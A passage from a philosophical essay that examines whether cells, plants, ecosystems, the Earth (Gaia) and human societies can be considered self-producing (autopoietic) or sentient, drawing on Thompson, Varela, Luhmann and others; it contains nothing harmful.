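The most developed proposal that Thompson discusses comes from Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka. They list capacities that they think most scientists would accept as jointly sufficient for consciousness, including selective attention, integrating information over time and telling oneself apart from the world. They propose that one ability, "unlimited associative learning", requires all of these capacities. An animal with this ability can learn that a new combination of a colour and a smell signals food, remember it across a gap in time, build further associations on it and revise them when the food stops coming. Ginsburg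 and Jablonka find evidence of it in most vertebrates, in octopuses and their relatives, and in some arthropods, such as honeybees. They suggest that nematode worms lack it.

The proposal does not show that bacteria feel nothing, because Ginsburg and Jablonka offer this kind of learning as a sign that consciousness is present, and a creature without the sign might still be conscious. Christopher Masciari and Peter Carruthers also point out that the capacities on the list may accompany consciousness without constituting it. Thompson, following Schwitzgebel, describes a circular problem. We need a tested theory to find out which creatures feel, but we cannot test a theory without already knowing which ones do.

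Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks that sentience comes in degrees, so he has to explain why bacteria could not have a faint degree of it. He admits that this question troubled him throughout his 2020 book on animal minds. He decides against sentience in bacteria because, when he looks at what they do, "feeling just seems to not be part of the picture". Thompson replies that he has no difficulty seeing feeling there, and that Margulis's films of microbes completely changed how he perceived life. Both impressions are weak evidence, because how a creature strikes an onlooker depends on what the onlooker already believes.

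Thompson has also given up his earlier reasons for thinking that only animals feel. One was that a creature can experience something only if it can form intentions about it, which a cell presumably cannot do. He now thinks this argument confused having a feeling with being able to recognize it as one's own. He concludes that the case for zoopsychism is as inconclusive as the case for biopsychism.

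We can still be more confident that dogs feel than that bacteria do. Dogs share the nerves and much of the brain anatomy involved in human pain, and we know about human pain independently of any theory. This is a good reason to think dogs feel pain, even if nobody can yet say where in the living world feeling stops. The unresolved part of zoopsychism is its claim that only animals feel.

### The dispute over cells

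Arthur Reber and František Baluška defend the boldest view that Thompson reports, that life and sentience began together and even the simplest cells feel. Their main argument is that bacteria learn, remember and adapt flexibly to changing surroundings, and that a creature without feelings could have only fixed reflexes. They reason that fixed reflexes would not have kept the first organisms alive, so those organisms must have felt something.

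The argument depends on the claim that flexibility requires feeling, but Thompson asks why adaptive self-regulation could not produce flexibility on its own. Ginsburg and Jablonka raised a similar objection in a 2020 review of Reber's book. A system can register and correct a departure from a healthy state, and to say that the correction involves something like feeling is "an axiom, not an argument". Thompson partly defends Reber and Baluška, arguing that scientists may reasonably adopt an axiom if it leads to fruitful experiments, and that success would count in its favour. That is fair, but it makes cellular sentience an unproven research programme, which cannot yet support premise (3).

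Reber and Baluška also look for structures in the cell that might produce feeling, such as excitable membranes, whose voltage changes when something stimulates them. They cite anaesthetics as further evidence, because substances that make people unconscious also make plants and some single-celled organisms, such as paramecia, stop responding. Andreas Draguhn, Jon Mallatt and David Robinson reply that anaesthetics have many effects on living tissue. A drug that stops a paramecium swimming may have interfered only with its membrane, so a loss of responsiveness need not mean a loss of feeling.

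A further difficulty for biopsychists is that, if a free-living cell feels, it is unclear what happens to that feeling when the cell becomes part of an animal. Reber and Baluška think that each cell keeps its own sentience and contributes to that of the whole organism. Thompson compares this to Leibniz's remark that we hear the sea's roar only because every wave affects us, though we cannot pick out any single wave. The comparison helps only in part, because it describes one listener taking in many sounds and does not explain how separate listeners could combine into one.

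### A bacterium and a pea plant

Biologists understand in detail how *E. coli* compares present chemical concentrations with earlier ones as it swims. Surface receptors control a chain of proteins that determines how often the cell tumbles. Enzymes slowly add chemical tags to the receptors and remove them, and these tags serve as a record of the last few seconds. Biologists can therefore explain what Thompson calls responding to value, and some of the flexibility that impresses Reber and Baluška, without referring to feeling.

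A biopsychist could object that we might also fully explain a dog's limp by its nerves and muscles without mentioning pain. This shows that we cannot infer that a bacterium feels nothing merely because we can explain its swimming without feeling. But the dog's likeness to human beings, who can say when they are in pain, gives us further evidence that it feels pain. A bacterium is much less like us, though it too produces electrical currents when stimulated. Its behaviour gives us almost no evidence either way about whether it feels.

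A pea plant is larger and just as plainly self-producing. In dry soil it balances one need against another by closing the pores in its leaves, which saves water but cuts off the carbon dioxide it needs. Plants also send electrical signals through their tissues. Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported in 2016 that pea seedlings could learn by association, but, as Thompson notes, a later attempt to replicate this failed. Even if it had succeeded in showing that peas learn, it would have taken a further argument to show that they feel.

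Plants also make it harder to say which individual feels. A strawberry plant sends out runners that root and grow into new plants, and for a while water and sugars can pass between the parent and the new plants. If every organism feels, it matters whether a strawberry patch is one organism or a dozen, and whether cutting a runner turns one feeling organism into two. Thompson thinks biopsychists are better able than panpsychists to draw such boundaries, since self-production at least picks out individuals. It picks them out clearly for bacteria, less clearly for strawberries, and presumably less clearly still for forests.

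### From organisms to larger wholes

Biopsychism says that organisms feel. If it is true, the trees and fungi in a forest feel, but the forest itself does so only if it is an organism too. Weber and Varela, who are among the theorists most sympathetic to the link between life and feeling, deny that even a many-celled organism is, as a whole, a second-order autopoietic unit. They think that an animal owes its autonomy as a whole to its nervous system. On this view, being a larger version of a self-producing cell would not be enough to give a dog a perspective, and a forest has no nervous system to give it autonomy as a whole.

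Thompson raises another problem that bears directly on collectives. According to the enactive approach, a cell is a sense-maker because it is autonomous, in that its processes sustain one another and would run down if separated. An ant colony and a person's immune system may also be autonomous in this sense, but people do not usually think of either as a sentient individual. If autonomy and sense-making were enough for feeling, the immune system of someone fighting off a cold might be a second subject with its own experience of the virus.

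A committed believer in colony minds could accept that the immune system feels, so the example does not refute premise (3). Anyone who finds that implausible must add a further condition for feeling and show that the forest or the city meets it. An ecologist might one day prove that a forest produces its own parts, maintains its own boundary and regulates itself in a drought. That would show that the forest, like the pea plant, responds to a lack of water, but not yet that it feels anything.

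## Ecosystems and the Earth as self-producing systems

In a village pond, algae grow in the sunlight, water fleas eat the algae, and sticklebacks eat the water fleas. Bacteria in the mud break down whatever dies and release nutrients that the algae take up again. In thirty years the pond may look much the same, although hardly any of its present inhabitants will still be alive. A cell also stays the same kind of thing while replacing its molecules, so it is reasonable to ask whether a pond, a forest or the Earth satisfies premise (1) of the argument from self-production, that the whole is autopoietic.

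### What makes the parts of a pond

The pond meets the first three points of the six-point key, the checklist for autopoietic units. It has a visible edge, it has components, and the properties of those components explain how they interact. Points 4 and 5 are harder to meet, because they require that the boundary's parts hold together through their own interactions and that the unit itself produce the boundary. A pond's edge is usually a bank of clay that a glacier left or a farmer dug. The edge also doesn't mark off the network that keeps the algae alive, since frogs climb over it, herons feed across it and leaves blow in from outside.

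Some ecosystems come closer to producing their own boundaries. Beavers build and repair the dam that holds the water in their pond. Bromeliads catch rainwater in a cup of overlapping leaves, where insect larvae and microbes break down fallen litter. The plant absorbs some of the nutrients and grows new leaves, so one member of this small ecosystem produces the wall around it. But many of the larvae turn into winged adults and fly off, and their young may grow up in a different plant.

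Point 6 concerns the other components. A stickleback hatches from an egg that another stickleback laid, and it builds its body out of its food. The pond provides oxygen, prey and somewhere to nest. It seems more natural to say that sticklebacks make sticklebacks and the pond makes this possible than to say that the pond makes them.

A defender could reply that an animal's cells also come from earlier cells, so if cell division counts as production by the animal, the breeding of sticklebacks could count as production by the pond. This is a fair point, but nearly all of a dog's cells descend from one fertilized egg, and signals from the rest of the body control when most of them divide. A pond's inhabitants, by contrast, come from many places (duckweed often arrives on the feet of ducks), and they breed whether or not the pond needs more of them.

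The systems researcher Dempster puts ecosystems in a separate category because they lack this boundary. She calls them "sympoietic", meaning that they produce collectively, unlike autopoietic systems, which define their own boundaries and have a higher degree of closure. On her account, a forest has an identity because its members keep interacting in similar patterns, regardless of where the forest ends. This describes forests well, but accepting it means giving up premise (1) for forests.

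### Closed networks of constraints

In 2014 Nei Nunes-Neto, Alvaro Moreno and Charbel El-Hani proposed a less demanding way to understand ecosystems than autopoiesis. It is based on constraints, which channel a flow of matter or energy while staying much the same themselves. An artery is a constraint on the flow of oxygen, because the oxygen would spread differently without it and the artery hardly changes as blood passes through. A system has closure of constraints if each constraint helps maintain at least one of the others and also depends on at least one of the others.

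In a meadow, for example, grass takes carbon dioxide from the air and builds it into leaves. Rabbits eat some of the leaves and take in part of the carbon. Fungi and bacteria break down dead grass and rabbits, releasing nutrients that the grass needs. Each group redirects the flow of carbon and depends on what another group does. Nunes-Neto and his colleagues use this closure to define ecological functions. Releasing nutrients is a function of decomposers because it is part of a closed network that also maintains the decomposers.

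Non-living things such as fire can also belong to the network. Some pines and larches in Eurasia shed their lower branches, so fires there tend to stay near the ground. These fires probably kill young spruces, which would otherwise grow and carry flames into the treetops. Fire therefore helps maintain the mixture of trees, and the trees help determine what kind of fire occurs. A fire that spread from a burning lorry would not belong to the network, because nothing in the forest maintains lorries.

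An ecosystem could have this kind of closure without being autopoietic, since its members could sustain one another without building one another or forming a boundary. But the philosopher Odenbaugh, in *Ecological Functions in Ecosystem Ecology*, objects that ecologists rarely provide evidence of such closure. It is easy to show that plants and decomposers in general depend on each other, but much harder to show this for the particular species in a wood, because the wood may survive the loss of a beetle species. Odenbaugh prefers a more modest account, in which a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of the larger system. Peck and Heiss are more hopeful and explore, as a possibility, whether closure of constraints could help explain how ecological communities remain stable.

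*Why the liberality criterion is dysfunctional for theories of ecological function* (2025) reports that philosophers of ecology defend at least four general theories of function. It proposes that a theory's description of functions is adequate if it helps people understand the phenomenon better. This is a sensible standard for ecologists, but a description could meet it without showing that a forest is a single thing, just as describing an epidemic as a wave may help a doctor without showing that the epidemic is a single thing.

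The lack of clear boundaries is also a problem for this account. The grass in the meadow takes in carbon dioxide that may have come from a cow in the next valley or a power station abroad. Rain washes nitrogen from the soil into a river, which carries it to the sea. If the closed network includes everything that helps to maintain its members, it is hard to keep it from including the whole planet. An ecologist might draw the boundary at the hedge because the study plot ends there, but that boundary would come from the design of the study rather than from the meadow itself.

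Closure also does not guarantee adaptivity, meaning self-regulation when conditions get worse. When pollen is scarce, bumblebees bite holes in the leaves of plants that have not yet flowered, and the damaged plants flower sooner. The bees need pollen for their own colonies, so their behaviour would make just as much sense if the ecosystem were only a collection of organisms living together. The example therefore does not show that the ecosystem is correcting a shortage.

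### What an ecosystem can learn

Power, Watson and colleagues (2015) make a more interesting case for regulation by the whole in *What can ecosystems learn?*, where they argue that ecological communities can learn in the way that some simple neural networks do. Their argument builds on a rule that the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed for the brain, often summed up as "neurons that fire together wire together". In its simplest form, the change in the connection between two neurons equals *r* × *x*₁ × *x*₂, where *r* is a learning rate and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the neurons' activity levels. If *r* is 0.1 and activity can be +1 or −1, the connection strengthens by 0.1 when both neurons are at +1. When one is at +1 and the other at −1, it changes by −0.1, and the two become more likely to differ in future.

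Power and colleagues treat the abundance of a species as the equivalent of a neuron's activity, and the effect of one species on another's growth as the equivalent of a connection between neurons. Natural selection plays the role of Hebb's rule. Suppose that two plants both thrive in wet years and compete for the same nutrients. Individuals that compete less with their usual neighbours tend to leave more offspring. After many generations the two species compete less, so each can more easily be common when the other is. At first they were common together only because of the rain, but now their reduced competition also helps.

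In computer simulations, communities that had evolved in this way could store several past states at once. They could return to a stored state from a random mixture of species, from a small fragment of that state, or after a disturbance. When the starting mixture was ambiguous, they moved towards the stored state it most resembled.

The result depends on some assumptions, including that the relationships between species vary in ways that offspring inherit. The simulations show what could happen, but finding out how often it does would take fieldwork. Power and colleagues mention the islands of Bali and Lombok, which have distinct sets of birds although only a short stretch of sea separates them. Other biologists have speculated that the birds on each island evolved together and now resist newcomers from the other, but nobody has established that this explains the difference.

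Power and colleagues claim only that ecosystems are capable of unsupervised learning, which reinforces whatever happens often. Supervised learning would require an outside signal that marks some results as better than others, so that the system changes to produce more of those. A lake that has been choked with algae for most of its recent history could come to "remember" the algae, because nothing in unsupervised learning favours states that help the lake to last. This kind of memory therefore doesn't amount to responding to things as good or bad for oneself. The same mathematics lets a small neural network recall a picture of a bird from one corner of it, and few people think the network sees the bird.

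### Fungal networks between trees

Popular writing about intelligent forests relies more on fungi than on simulations. Many fungi live on and in the roots of trees and give them water and nutrients in exchange for sugar. One fungus can connect the roots of several plants, forming what biologists call a common mycorrhizal network. In popular accounts, old trees use these networks to feed their own seedlings and to warn neighbours about insects. If this were true, a forest would have something a little like a nervous system, which Weber and Varela thought gave an animal its autonomy as a whole.

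In a 2023 review, Justine Karst, Melanie Jones and Jason Hoeksema challenged three popular claims about underground fungal networks. They accept that the networks exist, but according to the University of Alberta's *Do trees really ‘talk’ to each other through underground fungal networks?* (2023), they found no strong evidence that the networks benefit trees and their seedlings. Such evidence is hard to get because, when a researcher gives one tree a traceable form of carbon and later finds some of it in a neighbour, the carbon can have passed from one root to another through the soil without going through a shared fungus.

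The reviewers also analysed how more than 1,500 papers had used the evidence, and found that the percentage of unsupported claims had doubled over 25 years, according to ScienceAlert's *Does a vast network of fungi connect forests?* Scientists were also more inclined to cite positive effects of the networks. The reviewers wrote that some of the unsupported citations "came from earlier publications of our own".

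These figures measure how carefully scientists cite one another, so they do not rule out that trees help each other through fungi. Better experiments may find that they do. For now, though, the networks are poor evidence that a forest coordinates itself. Even a flow of sugar from one tree to another would not be enough, just as water flowing downhill from one field to the next does not make the two fields a coordinated whole.

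### Gaia as an autopoietic system

The Earth's boundary is easier to find than an ecosystem's because the planet receives a great deal of sunlight but very little matter from space. In the early 1970s the British chemist James Lovelock and the American biologist Lynn Margulis proposed the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things, the air, the oceans and the rocks form a single system that keeps the planet fit for life. While thinking about how to detect life on Mars, Lovelock had noticed that the Earth's atmosphere is far from chemical equilibrium because organisms keep replacing gases that would otherwise react away.

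Lovelock usually compared Gaia to a device with feedback, such as a thermostat. In *Margulis, Autopoiesis, Gaia*, the literary scholar Clarke (2019) traces how Margulis instead began to describe the planet as autopoietic in the mid-1980s. She wrote in 1990 that the smallest recognizable autopoietic entity is a bacterial cell and the largest is Gaia. But she came to deny that Gaia is an organism. In her 1998 memoir she called it an "emergent property" of interaction among organisms, the planet they live on and the sun.

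Clarke develops this into the view that Gaia is "metabiotic", meaning a self-producing system made up of living and non-living parts. He borrows the distinction between living and non-living self-production from Luhmann's theory of society, which lets him call Gaia autopoietic without calling it alive. But premise (2) rests on a claim about living systems, so this view makes it harder to defend.

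Margulis sometimes used the term very broadly. In a 1985 letter to Lovelock, she wrote that the two Viking landers on Mars had been autopoietic until mission control switched them off, because they were connected to a larger autopoietic system. She also wrote in the letter that machines are not autopoietic on their own. The two statements are compatible only if a thing can count as autopoietic by being part of an autopoietic system. By that standard, the water in a cell is autopoietic too, and the word no longer distinguishes a self-producing system from its ingredients.

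### Rubin, Veloz and Maldonado's tests

In *Beyond planetary-scale feedback self-regulation*, Rubin, Veloz and Maldonado (2021) tried to test formally whether Gaia is autopoietic. They thought earlier supporters of the idea had relied on intuition. They looked for a planetary chemistry that produces itself rather than for feedback, which they thought does not distinguish living systems from other regulated ones.

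Rubin and colleagues chose sixteen reactions to represent the Earth's chemistry from its early history to the present. Most take place in organisms. Photosynthesis, for example, turns carbon dioxide and water into sugar and oxygen, and respiration turns sugar and oxygen back into carbon dioxide and water. A few, such as the reaction of hydrogen and oxygen in the atmosphere to form water, need no organisms. They also assumed that iron oxide, dissolved iron, carbon monoxide, sulphate and glucose flow in from outside the network.

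Their main test comes from chemical organization theory. To pass, a set of substances must be closed and self-maintaining. It is closed if the reactions possible among its members never produce anything outside the set. It is self-maintaining if all those reactions can run together, at some combination of speeds, without a net loss of any member. A set that passes is called an "organization", in a narrower sense than Maturana's.

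Rubin and colleagues found four closed sets, three of them self-maintaining. The largest contains all twenty substances in the network, and they compare it to the Earth of roughly the last half-billion years. They suggest that a set of eighteen could correspond to an earlier Earth, when oxygen was building up in the air. The smallest set, which they call a plausible beginning for Gaia, contains only the five substances that flow in.

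The smallest set is a very weak example of self-production. None of the sixteen reactions can run with those five substances alone, so the set produces nothing. It passes because the substances keep arriving and nothing uses them up. Including glucose among the supplies is also awkward, because organisms make nearly all the glucose on Earth today, and it is therefore part of what a self-producing planet would have to make.

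The other test uses the zero deficiency theorem, a result from the 1970s about when a reaction network must have a stable balance, whatever the rate constants of its reactions. The theorem applies only if two conditions hold. The network has to be weakly reversible, which means that whenever a reaction turns one combination of substances into another, some chain of reactions leads back. Its deficiency also has to be zero, where

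deficiency = combinations − groups − independent changes.

"Combinations" are the collections of substances on one side of a reaction, and "groups" are the separate clusters into which the reactions link them. "Independent changes" are the ways the reactions can alter the amounts, leaving out any that can be made by combining others. The deficiency is 38 − 17 − 16 = 5 for the full network, 30 − 13 − 15 = 2 for the intermediate set, and 6 − 1 − 5 = 0 for the inflow alone. But the theorem doesn't apply to any of the three, because none is weakly reversible.

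Rubin and colleagues take this to indicate that the Earth owes its long stability to well-linked pathways of production. That does not follow, because the theorem describes one way for a network to be stable. A network that does not meet its conditions may be stable for another reason or may be unstable. Support for an autopoietic Earth therefore has to come from the closure test.

### A network of three chemicals

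A small invented network shows what it takes to pass the closure test. Suppose that a chemical *s* flows in from outside. One molecule of *s* and one of *a* can combine to make two of *b*, and a molecule of *b* can turn into one of *a*:

- nothing → *s*
- *s* + *a* → 2*b*
- *b* → *a*

Every closed set must contain *s*, because *s* arrives whatever else is present. The set {*s*} is closed, because *s* cannot react by itself. The set {*s*, *a*} is not closed, because its members produce *b*, and {*s*, *b*} is not closed, because *b* turns into *a*. The only other closed set is {*s*, *a*, *b*}.

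To check whether the full set is self-maintaining, we need to find speeds at which every reaction runs and no chemical declines. These speeds work:

| Reaction | Times per second | Change in *s* | Change in *a* | Change in *b* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing → *s* | 2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| *s* + *a* → 2*b* | 2 | −2 | −2 | +4 |
| *b* → *a* | 3 | 0 | +3 | −3 |
| Total | | 0 | +1 | +1 |

Other speeds also work if *s* arrives at least as fast as *a* uses it up, and *b* → *a* runs at least as often as *s* + *a* → 2*b* but no more than twice as often. So {*s*, *a*, *b*} passes. The set {*s*} also passes, for the same trivial reason as the five inflowing substances in the planetary model.

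The full set does something like self-production, because *a* helps to make *b* and *b* becomes *a*. It also grows, adding one molecule of *a* and one of *b* each second. But the network has no boundary and cannot repair itself or respond to danger. If *s* stops arriving, the reactions use up what is left and then stop.

A hydrogen flame, which nobody considers alive, would also pass. Single hydrogen atoms in the flame react with oxygen to make other reactive fragments, which react with more hydrogen to release more hydrogen atoms. In a simplified version with three reactions, the flame consumes three molecules of hydrogen and one of oxygen, and produces two molecules of water and a net gain of two single hydrogen atoms. The fragments are therefore closed and self-maintaining as long as fuel and oxygen flow in. But the flame fails the six-point key at point 4, as a candle flame does.

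The test may identify something that a self-producing planet would need. If a planet's chemistry could not replace what it used up at any combination of reaction speeds, it could not last without a store or a new supply. But passing the test shows only that suitable speeds exist, and someone would have to measure the Earth's real reactions to find out whether they run at such speeds. Rubin and colleagues describe their network as a toy model and acknowledge that their methods do not cover cognition or anticipation. Their result is evidence of chemistry that could sustain itself, but it falls far short of showing that the Earth is alive.

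### The atmosphere as a boundary

The closure test ignores location, so carbon dioxide counts as the same substance whether it is in the air or the sea. Rubin and colleagues therefore argue separately that the atmosphere is the Earth's boundary. Plants and microbes produce its oxygen, most of its methane and many of the particles around which clouds form. Some of the oxygen becomes ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light that would damage life below.

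This is a better case than the pond's clay bank. It partly meets point 5 of the key, since the system makes important parts of its own boundary. Point 4 is harder to meet. A cell membrane holds itself together, but gravity holds the air to the Earth, as it does on Mars, where no known organism helped produce the atmosphere. If all life on Earth died, the atmosphere would change a great deal over time, but most of it would remain.

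The Earth's boundary is also hard to locate. In an interview with Datta in *On Gaian Systems*, Clarke describes Gaia as a film about twenty kilometres thick, which thins out into space above and extends into the rock below, where microbes live at great depths. He accepts that Gaia has no membrane like a cell's and says instead that "Gaia is a membrane". This abandons the comparison that made the atmosphere seem important. If the whole network is the membrane, the idea of a boundary adds nothing to the idea of a network.

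Rubin and colleagues also refer to attempts to give the Earth a statistical boundary, a different notion that doesn't require anything like a wall. On the stricter six-point key, the Earth does better than a pond but probably still fails. A supporter could argue that the Earth's boundary should be excused, as an animal's hair and tooth enamel have to be. But hair is a minor exception in a body that otherwise makes its parts, whereas the boundary is one of the two main parts of the definition of autopoiesis.

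### Regulation in a population of one

In the early 1980s the biologists W. Ford Doolittle and Richard Dawkins raised an evolutionary objection to the Gaia hypothesis. Natural selection can explain why *E. coli* has receptors that help it find food, because bacteria with better receptors left more descendants. The Earth has no parents or offspring and has not competed with other Earths, so it is hard to see how it could have acquired mechanisms for keeping itself habitable, except by luck.

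The objection casts doubt on whether the Earth is adaptive, which premise (2) requires. A planet might produce many of its own parts and still have no way of avoiding disaster. But the objection does not show that the Earth fails to produce itself, since a mule produces itself without reproducing. Clarke readily describes Gaia as a "population of one", and he likewise says that ecological communities can last and mature without having "baby ecosystems".

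Lovelock replied with Daisyworld, a computer model of a planet that grows only black and white daisies under a brightening sun. When the planet is cool, black daisies spread and warm it by absorbing light. As the sun grows hotter, white daisies take over and cool the planet by reflecting light. The temperature stays fairly steady for a long time, although each daisy only grows where it can. The model shows that regulation is possible without competition between planets. But the earth scientist James Kirchner has argued that real vegetation may destabilize the temperature. Warmer weather allows forests to spread towards the poles, where they darken the ground and warm it further.

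Doolittle himself later offered a way to reconcile Gaia with natural selection, arguing that selection can work through survival alone. Suppose life begins on a thousand planets, and happens to steady the climate on some while poisoning the air or freezing the oceans on others. After three billion years, most of the planets that still have life will be ones where it steadied the climate, even though no planet reproduced. A biosphere that survives longer also has more time to acquire other features that help it last.

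This is a good answer to the claim that Gaia contradicts Darwin, but it does not show that the Earth regulates itself. People could only find themselves on a planet where life had survived, so a planet where it had survived by luck might look much like a self-regulating one to its inhabitants. Selection through survival is also less able to build up adaptations than selection among bacteria. A bacterium with a slightly better receptor passes it on to millions of descendants, in which later mutations can improve it further, but a planet has no descendants to inherit its slightly steadier climate.

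The Earth's regulation has sometimes failed seriously. When microbes began to release large amounts of oxygen, the oxygen removed much of the methane that had kept the planet warm, and Rubin and colleagues connect this with ancient ice ages. They regard such catastrophes as changes of structure that left the Earth's organization intact, as a cell can change its enzymes and still be the same cell. This view is consistent, but it makes the claim that the Earth maintains itself difficult to test. If ice ages, asteroid impacts and mass extinctions don't count against the claim, very little short of the end of all life would.

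Rubin and colleagues also suggest that the Earth may anticipate events. Their example is the Amazon, where trees release extra water vapour before the season changes, which draws in moist air from the ocean. The trees may be anticipating the change in some sense, but this gives no separate reason to think that the planet anticipates anything. The researchers also warn that an autonomous Earth might respond unpredictably if people sprayed sulphate particles into the air to reflect sunlight. The caution may be wise, but people can prepare for something unpredictable, such as the weather, without thinking of it as autonomous.

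### What "sentience" means for a planet

Margulis and her son Dorion Sagan called the last chapter of one of their books "Sentient Symphony", and Clarke writes of "planetary cognition". In the interview with Datta, Clarke says he takes Margulis's "sentience" to mean what Maturana and Varela called cognition, which he describes as an ability to sense and respond to one's environment. Gaia is sentient in that sense if it maintains itself in response to what happens inside and around it, though a reader could easily take "Sentient Symphony" and "planetary cognition" to mean that the Earth feels something.

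Clarke argues that if Gaia is autopoietic, then it is cognitive in some fashion, because cognition comes with the concept of autopoiesis. He is applying premise (2) to the planet as a matter of definition. He adds that the living parts of the system contribute the cognitive element. One could accept this last claim and conclude only that the Earth contains a vast number of cognitive organisms, just as a city in mourning contains thousands of people who grieve.

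The word "sentience" is still ambiguous, because Clarke also describes it as the "self-feeling of living systems" and says that Gaia's cognition comes from countless points of sensation in living things. Margulis and Sagan's claim that every cell is aware has the same ambiguity. Even if microbes feel, Clarke would need a further argument to show that the planet has feelings of its own.

He does not seem to want that conclusion. He told Datta that Gaia is cognitive but has no thoughts, that it makes no meaning for itself, and that people should not personify it as a subject. He does not even think it is alive "per se". Gaia could have feelings without having thoughts, since a newborn baby presumably feels hunger without thinking about it. But if Gaia is not a subject at all, it cannot have feelings.

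## Societies as self-producing systems

Social organizations run their own affairs and keep their identity while their members come and go. Almost everyone who worked for a large old hospital a century ago is dead, and builders have replaced most of its wards, but it is still the same hospital. Mingers (1995) explains in *Autopoietic Organizations and Social Systems* that this resemblance to living things led people to ask from the start whether organizations and societies are autopoietic too.

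### Stafford Beer's preface

The British management theorist Stafford Beer was sure that societies are self-producing systems. In the early 1970s he was helping Salvador Allende's government in Chile build a system for regulating the economy, modelled on the nervous system. Sáez Rubilar, in *El problema de la autopoiesis y los sistemas históricos*, quotes Varela's recollection that Beer liked the essay on autopoiesis so much that its authors asked him for a preface, and that he agreed at once.

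In the preface, Stafford Beer wrote that "any cohesive social institution is an autopoietic system", and he listed firms, schools, hospitals, professional bodies, government departments and whole countries. His reasons were that an institution survives, that its way of surviving meets the criteria for autopoiesis, and that it may change its whole appearance and apparent purpose as it does so. Survival through change does little to prove autopoiesis, since a folk song can last for centuries while singers alter its words and tune, yet the song does not produce anything. The claim that institutions meet the criteria matters more. Beer says he once read the whole book just to check institutions against the criteria at every point, but he does not set out the results.

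He accepted that institutions must then be alive. "That certainly sounds odd, but it cannot be helped", he wrote. But Maturana and Varela equate life only with autopoiesis in physical space, so a hospital would be alive only if it physically produced itself. Most hospitals do not, since they buy their beds and hire nurses whom other institutions have trained.

Stafford Beer also thought that autopoiesis explains why reform is so difficult. Every institution belongs to a larger one, which keeps treating it as if it had not changed. Someone who tries to change his life may fail because his family insists that he is still his old self, and a country that tries to become socialist has to trade in a capitalist world. These are shrewd observations, but the family's expectations explain the failure even if the family does not produce its own parts. Beer also writes that institutions "perceive" themselves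 and one another, but he gives no reason to think that an institution perceives anything beyond what its members perceive.

### Maturana and Varela's disagreement

Maturana and Varela asked in the essay whether human societies are biological systems, meaning whether the relations that make a group of people a society depend on the members' own autopoiesis. They wrote that they did not fully agree on the answer and had postponed the discussion. They had also planned an appendix on social and ethical questions, but never agreed on its contents. They were wary partly because people had used the theory of evolution to justify sacrificing individuals to the species or the state, and they expected others to use or abuse whatever they wrote about society.

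In his 1980 introduction, Maturana proposed that a social system is a collection of autopoietic systems that interact as they maintain themselves, and so form the medium in which they do it. In a fishing village, for example, people make their living by mending one another's nets, selling fish and lending money. He wrote that someone who takes part without his own autopoiesis being involved "is being used by the social system but is not one of its members".

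On this account, the members produce themselves and live in the society. Maturana calls the society homeostatic because it stabilizes the relations that define it, but his definition does not require it to be autopoietic. He attributes pleasure and displeasure to individual people, who act on their preferences and so affect one another's lives. His definition does not imply that a nation has feelings of its own.

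Maturana later used "social" even more narrowly, reserving it in *What Is Sociology?* (2015) for relations of mutual care, honesty and collaboration. This definition excludes relations that sociologists would want to study, such as a lawsuit between neighbours.

Varela rejected the idea that societies are autopoietic, and Whitaker (1995) quotes his reasons. Varela distinguished autopoiesis from autonomy. A system is autonomous, in his sense, if its components interact in ways that regenerate the network of interactions and set the system apart from its background. An autopoietic system must also produce its components, which gives it a "topological boundary". Varela accepted that societies may be autonomous, but he thought it "very farfetched to describe social interactions in terms of production of components", and he pointed out that animal societies have no topological boundary.

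An amateur choir illustrates his point. Rehearsals make concerts possible, and concerts bring in money and new singers, which make further rehearsals possible. The choir could therefore be autonomous, but it did not produce the singers, and when they go home after a rehearsal, nothing around them corresponds to a membrane.

One could argue that the choir does produce tenors, by training people who could not sing the part before. This argument has some force, since a cell also makes its molecules from outside materials. But it treats roles as the components, and Varela was objecting to the idea that a society produces people. A tenor can also belong to a family, a trade union and a chess club, and can leave the choir without dying, whereas a liver cell ordinarily dies outside the body. The German sociologist Peter Hejl, whose work Whitaker discusses, made a similar point about multiple membership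 and concluded that social systems are not self-maintaining.

Whitaker reports that Maturana and Varela had reached a compromise by 1987. They compared societies with organisms, but said that human societies give their components as much autonomy as possible, while organisms give theirs very little. Varela still objected to applying autopoiesis to societies. In a 1994 preface that Sáez Rubilar quotes, he called it an abuse of language to turn a network of production into "interactions between people" and a cell membrane into the "edge" of a human group.

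If Varela is right, societies do not satisfy premise (1) of the argument from self-production, that the whole is autopoietic. A defender of the argument could start from autonomy instead, but would then need new support for premise (2), that whatever is autopoietic is cognitive.

### Luhmann's society of communications

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann agreed that societies do not produce people, and concluded that people are not the components of society. According to *Niklas Luhmann's Adoption of The Teory of Autopoietic Systems* (2005), he took up autopoiesis in the early 1980s and made it part of his central work, *Soziale Systeme* (1984).

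Luhmann began by making the concept of autopoiesis more abstract. As *Luhmann's Autopoietic Social System* summarizes it, a system is autopoietic if its elements are produced entirely by its own elements. This definition does not mention molecules or membranes, so it can apply to more than living systems. Minds also qualify, because thoughts lead to further thoughts, and so do social systems, whose elements are communications.

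Luhmann defines a communication as a combination of three selections, which he calls information, utterance and understanding. Suppose a woman leaves a note on the fridge that reads "no milk". The information is the fact she selected from the many she could have mentioned, and the utterance is her choice to write it down and put it there. Understanding occurs, and the communication is complete, only when her husband reads the note and takes it as a message. If he thinks she is telling him to stop drinking milk, he has misunderstood her, but in *Extracts from Luhmann* misunderstanding counts as a form of understanding. She therefore could not have produced the communication in her own head.

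A communication is a brief event, so the social system continues only if another communication follows and connects with it, perhaps by answering it, disputing it or asking what it meant. The husband might ask whether he should go to the shop, and his question makes sense because of the note. Luhmann holds that communications arise and exist only within a network of other communications.

People are still necessary, but Luhmann places their minds and bodies in society's environment. The husband may think about the milk all afternoon, but his thoughts affect the exchange only if he says something, and what he says is not the thought itself. Luhmann calls the relation between minds and society "structural coupling", a term he took from Maturana. Two systems are structurally coupled when each repeatedly triggers changes in the other, but each system's own structure determines how it changes.

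### A court ruling

Law is one of Luhmann's main examples. Suppose a ferry sinks after its captain ignores a storm warning, and a passenger's widow sues the ferry company. The company argues that only the captain was to blame. The judge finds an earlier case in which a court held a barge owner responsible for a reckless pilot, applies the same principle to the ferry and orders the company to pay. Eight years later, a court relies on the ferry ruling to decide a case about a coach driver who drove into a flood.

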